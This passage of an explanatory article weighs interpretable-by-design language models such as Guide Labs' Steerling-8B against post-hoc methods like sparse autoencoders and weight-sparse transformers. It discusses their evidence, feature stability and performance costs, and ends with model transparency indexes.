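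This is more informative than one stability score for a whole clustering, because it shows which groups to trust. The groups also had some outside support, since many of the stars belong to clusters that astronomers had identified by position. All the stars from one of these known clusters fell within a single chemical group, and 98.8 per cent of those from another fell within a different group. But choosing eight clusters over the more stable two was a design choice. Chang and colleagues gave their reason, so a reader who disagrees can use two instead. They also note that the chemistry of the stars varies continuously, so even a reliable group may have no sharp edge.

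None of these studies tested the diabetes clusters this broadly. Analysts could vary the scaling, the variables, the treatment of outliers and the number of clusters together, and report how often each patient is grouped with the same patients. *Statistical Testing Framework for Clustering Pipelines by Selective Inference* (2026) offers a significance test that accounts for the whole pipeline, including outlier removal and feature selection. An ordinary test would be misleading because it would check for differences between groups that k-means had produced by separating patients who differ. The corrected test can guard against that mistake within one pipeline, but analysts would still have to run the other pipelines to find out whether they group the same patients together.

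## Language models built to be interpretable and language models explained afterwards

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts missing ones. A large neural network called a transformer turns each position in the text into a hidden state, a list of numbers, most of which mean nothing individually. Researchers usually train the model first and look for meaning in those numbers afterwards. The company Guide Labs tried to build meaning into them during training.

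Guide Labs released the resulting 8-billion-parameter model in February 2026. Its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes it as the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to the input, to concepts people understand and to its training data.

### A layer of named concepts

Steerling-8B is based on the concept bottleneck, an idea from 2020. For example, a bank could train a network to turn a loan applicant's file into a few understandable scores, such as "unstable income", and then decide using a weighted sum of those scores. The decision depends on nothing else, so the sum explains it exactly, but how the network gets from the file to the scores remains a black box.

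No fixed list of concepts covers everything needed to write a sentence. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's technical report, therefore split the hidden state $h$ into three parts:

$$h=\hat{k}+\hat{u}+\varepsilon$$

Each concept has its own vector and an activation between 0 and 1. The first part, $\hat{k}$, is the sum of the vectors of 33,732 named concepts, each multiplied by its activation. The second, $\hat{u}$, is the same kind of sum over 101,196 unnamed concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is what remains. In the final model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at any position.

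A token's score is the product of the hidden state and that token's weights $W_y$, so the score splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y=\hat{k}\cdot W_y+\hat{u}\cdot W_y+\varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

Suppose the hidden state is (3, 2) and the weights for the word "loan" are (1, 2), which gives the word a score of 7. The named concept "banking" has the vector (4, 0) and an activation of 0.5, so it contributes (2, 0) to the hidden state and adds 2 to the score. The unnamed concepts contribute (0.5, 1.5) and add 3.5. The residual is (0.5, 0.5), which adds the remaining 1.5.

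The split would be exact even if the concept vectors were meaningless, because the residual is defined as the remainder. If we replace the vector for "banking" with a meaningless one, (0, −4), its contribution becomes −4, the residual's becomes 7.5, and the total is still 7. We could split an ordinary model's scores in the same way, and the parts would still add up exactly. For the same reason, removing the concept layer from the finished model would leave its ordinary predictions unchanged.

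Training therefore determines whether the split means anything. Madsen and colleagues reward the model for activating the concepts listed in a passage's labels, and for using the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones miss. They penalise correlation between the two sets of concepts, and randomly drop the residual so that the model can't rely on it too heavily. For at least half of the predictions in the main training run, they replace the model's named activations with the correct labels, which discourages it from encoding other information in them.

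### Where the names come from

Training the concept layer required an enormous amount of labelled text. Guide Labs produced it with a system called Atlas, which depends heavily on clustering:

1. A language model read 44 million short passages and wrote tags for each, about 14 million distinct tags in all.
2. Another model converted the tags into vectors, and k-means sorted these into 80,000 clusters.
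3. A language model rated the clusters for coherence, and the team discarded about 17,000 of them.
4. A language model named the rest. After merging near-duplicates, the team had about 33,600 concepts and added 126 labels for such things as tone.
5. A smaller model, trained on these results, labelled 1.5 trillion tokens of text.

Steerling's concepts therefore depend on the choices behind a k-means clustering. Madsen and colleagues tried between 100 and 100,000 clusters and found that coherence levelled off between 40,000 and 80,000. This supports choosing 80,000, but it would also have supported 40,000, which might have produced different concepts.

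The labels are also fairly noisy. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how well the final labels fitted passages that the labelling model hadn't seen. The average rating was 2.94, where 3 means the concept is moderately present. Madsen and colleagues counted a 2, which means weakly or tangentially present, as a success.

To check whether the names made sense to people, they gave nine annotators lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept, without showing them the concept's name. The annotators found a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of cases and called 17 per cent incoherent or noisy. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where each name came from.

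| Source of the name | Average fit, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar vector | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in a library classification | 2.08 |
| Generic filler | 1.62 |

This is good evidence that a language model can name such word lists at least as well as people can. However, the 34 concepts are only about 0.1 per cent of the library. The words also came from the training text, not from Steerling, so a name that suits a group of passages can still be wrong for the vector Steerling learns.

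Madsen and colleagues tested the vectors separately by finding the tokens whose scores each vector raises most. A language model rated how well those tokens matched the concept's name, giving an average of 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means a partial match with significant off-topic tokens and 4 means a good match with minor noise. This is encouraging because the main training objective didn't directly require the match, but the human study didn't cover these vectors.

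### What the concept layer costs

Madsen and colleagues compared models with and without the concept layer, in sizes from 10 million to 5 billion parameters. Some models predicted the next token, as most language models do, and others filled in hidden tokens, as Steerling does in blocks of 64. They concluded from the fitted curves that the layer causes a small, fixed shift in how performance scales, rather than a penalty that grows with size.

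The evidence for this is weaker than the report suggests. It describes the experiments as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the listed budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. The budgets for models with and without the layer overlap only across a roughly tenfold range. Steerling used roughly 250 times the largest of these budgets, and the report gives no results for an equally large model without the layer.

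The curves predicted an error of 2.61 for Steerling, fairly close to the actual 2.72. But the prediction came only from models with the concept layer, so it shows that their performance is predictable, not how much the layer reduces it. The smallest models were also at an unusual disadvantage, because the layer made up about 89 per cent of their parameters, compared with 4 per cent of Steerling's.

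All four of the report's interpretability measures improved with more compute. One of them, the error in predicting a passage's concepts, is hard to interpret because the test passages have only about eight labels each out of 33,732. Steerling's error is 0.002, and by my calculation, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would score about 0.0023.

The report also compares Steerling with other models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table gives average scores before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests. The scores in the two columns come from different sets of tests.

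| Model | Before, seven tests | After, six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | Not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues describe Steerling as within about 10 per cent of its peers. This is roughly right before instruction tuning, when the peers average 57.8, but after tuning the peers average 45.4 and Steerling is 26 per cent behind.

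Neither gap isolates the effect of interpretability on performance, because Steerling differs from its peers in other ways. It used less compute, and its main training run included too little mathematics and code. The run also hid too much of the text in its later stages, which lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Further training raised that score from 29.8 to 46.4 per cent. Without these mistakes, the gap might have been smaller.

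### How far the interpretability reaches

In Lipton's terms, only the last step of Steerling is decomposable. A user can learn that "banking" raised the score for "loan", but a 32-layer transformer activated "banking" through a calculation that nobody can follow by hand. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that people can understand the whole model. They define inherent interpretability as "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries". The definition is clear, but it covers much less than most readers would expect from the phrase.

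Some information also bypasses the concepts through the residual, which Steerling keeps even though Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* states that "every prediction must go through concepts". When Madsen and colleagues removed the residual from a smaller model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, fell from 36 to 31 per cent.

They report that concepts, including unnamed ones, account for 87.6 per cent of the size of the contributions to Steerling's scores. In the "loan" example, the same measure would be 5.5/7, or 79 per cent, although the named concept contributed only 2/7, or 29 per cent. The figure can therefore be high even when named concepts contribute little.

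People can name the other concepts later. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes some that respond to British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. These names are useful, but they are post-hoc explanations of what the model learned.

Even a named concept may encode more than its name suggests. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. Its contribution to the score would be correct even though its label was incomplete. Their training methods discourage this but don't rule it out. The penalty for overlap between named and unnamed concepts detects only linear relationships, and the measured overlap nearly doubled during instruction tuning, from 1.55 to 2.86.

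A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, warns that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts don't cause its decisions. The best evidence against this comes from steering, which adds a concept's vector to the hidden states while the model writes. In a test with 72 concepts, a language model rated the text from 0 to 2 on both how strongly it expressed the concept and its quality.

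| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention, after main training | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt, after main training | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering, after main training | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

The vectors clearly can affect what Steerling writes, although roughly a third of concepts failed to activate at any strength before the further training, which included training on responding to steering. The test doesn't show that the same concepts drive unsteered text. The vectors also enter the transformer below the concept layer, so the test is better evidence for the vectors than for the layer's division of a score.

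The claim about tracing text to training data is weaker still. Steerling's software looks for training passages that resemble the output, using a separate model's representation of each passage and a small network that translates between the two models' representations. Madsen and colleagues say this finds similar passages but doesn't establish what caused the output.

### Learning a dictionary of features afterwards

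Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for concepts in an already trained model. The method needs no labels and leaves the original model unchanged. SAEs are popular because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so naming the neurons one by one rarely works.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the standard form. An encoder turns a hidden state $h$ into a longer list of feature activations $z$, most of them zero, and a decoder uses those features to reconstruct the hidden state:

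$$z=\sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat{h}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}z+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps the activations from being negative and sets most of them to zero. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the vector for one feature, so the columns form a dictionary. Training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2+\alpha L_{\mathrm{reg}}(z)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, penalises activity, often by summing the activations. A common alternative, TopK, keeps only the $k$ largest activations. Researchers then name a feature by examining the passages that activate it, or ask a language model to do so.

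The formula for $\hat{h}$ closely resembles Steerling's sum of concept vectors. The main differences are that Steerling has labels for some of its concepts and learns the concepts together with the language model, whereas an SAE is trained after the language model.

The analyst has to choose the dictionary's size and the number of features that may be active at once. More features can reconstruct the hidden states more accurately, but one broad feature may split into several narrow ones. As with the number of clusters in k-means, the analyst can't tell from reconstruction error which description is right.

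### Whether the same features come back

If SAEs found the model's own concepts, training one again from a different random start should produce the same features. To test this, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs, each with about 33,000 features, on the same data from a small language model, Pythia 160M. They paired the features and counted a pair as shared if its vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (identical directions have a similarity of 1) in both the encoder and the decoder.

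The SAEs shared only 42 per cent of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of one SAE's features still appeared in none of the others.

Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. The overlap was lower for TopK SAEs than for SAEs with a penalty on total activation, and earlier studies of small SAEs with such a penalty had found over 90 per cent of features shared.

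A feature can have a sensible explanation and still not appear in another sparse autoencoder (SAE). One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its explanation predicted well when the feature was active. The closest match in the other SAE responded to single characters or small groups of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the hidden states in a useful way but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

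Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The 75 per cent average isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure of 42 per cent, because they used a different model and a looser matching rule.

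The unstable features mattered less than the stable ones. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many because unstable features are active less often. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns, such as fragments of words.

The unstable features from different runs pointed in different directions, but together they covered much the same part of the space of hidden states. In the same way, one person can describe positions in a town by distances north and east, and another by distances along two diagonal streets. Both systems cover the same town, though they share no directions. An analyst could therefore trust that there is something in that part of the space without trusting the particular features that one SAE uses to describe it. Gerasimov and colleagues also built more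 stable SAEs from features that recurred across runs, with little loss in reconstruction.

SAEs have done less well against simple baselines. Madsen and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs with random components matched fully trained ones at detecting concepts and editing a model's behaviour. They also cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which simple methods beat SAEs at steering. Guide Labs stands to benefit if SAEs fail, but other researchers report similar problems. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues' finding that SAEs can yield plausible explanations even for a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing.

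Madsen and colleagues argue that fixing the concepts before training avoids the Rashomon problem, in which equally good models have conflicting explanations. The names are then fixed, but two training runs could still give the concept "banking" different vectors and contributions. Steerling's unnamed concepts don't have fixed names, so they could depend on the random initialization much as SAE features do.

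### Transformers with few connections

OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes an attempt to make the transformer itself easier to follow by training models with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each part connects to few others. The researchers looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could perform each of several simple tasks. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers with a similar prediction error. Disabling a circuit badly damaged performance on its task, which is good evidence that the model used it.

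*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, which isn't true of ordinary transformers. Explaining single weights gets closer to the model's mechanism than a concept layer or an SAE does.

These models retain only some of the language ability of ordinary ones. The tests involve small models and simple tasks, such as completing code, so they don't show that anyone could read a model as capable as Steerling in this way. Each small circuit explains one behaviour, so a person would have to understand a great many circuits to follow the whole model. OpenAI's researchers also trained sparse models with "bridges" that translate to and from the hidden states of an existing ordinary model. These might help people study the ordinary model, but the explanation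 would depend on how faithful the bridges are.

### Open models that nobody can read

Publishing a language model's training pipeline is separate from making the model interpretable. The Allen Institute for AI releases its OLMo models with their weights, training data, code and training records, so outsiders can examine what went into a model and, with enough computing power, repeat the training. But OLMo is an ordinary transformer with billions of parameters, and the released materials do not make it possible to follow a prediction by hand.

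OLMo's openness is still useful. Madsen and colleagues based Steerling's further training on OLMo 2's published recipe and took their instruction data from OLMo 3. They also describe OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages in the training data that match a model's output word for word. Like Steerling's search for similar passages, OLMoTrace doesn't prove that a passage caused the output, but anyone can check the match.

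Steerling's report shows how publishing design choices can help. It gives the data mixture, the settings and the small experiments behind many of these choices. According to the report, the masking schedule that later lowered MMLU scores was chosen because it had a slight advantage in a test on a smaller model. The choice was therefore transparent in Roscher and colleagues' sense, though it turned out to be wrong at full scale. Because the report plots the schedule against the test scores, readers can see when the decline began.

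Most large developers disclose much less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators and reports that they scored worse than before. aicatnews' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a secondary summary, gives an average of 40, with IBM first and xAI and Midjourney last. The researchers had tightened several indicators and added new ones, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean companies disclosed less.

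Seven of the 13 companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted reports on their own models, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The researchers prepared the reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Neither Guide Labs nor the Allen Institute for AI was among the 13.

Even complete disclosure doesn't make a training run easy to repeat. Steerling's main run took 320 A100 processors about 21 days.
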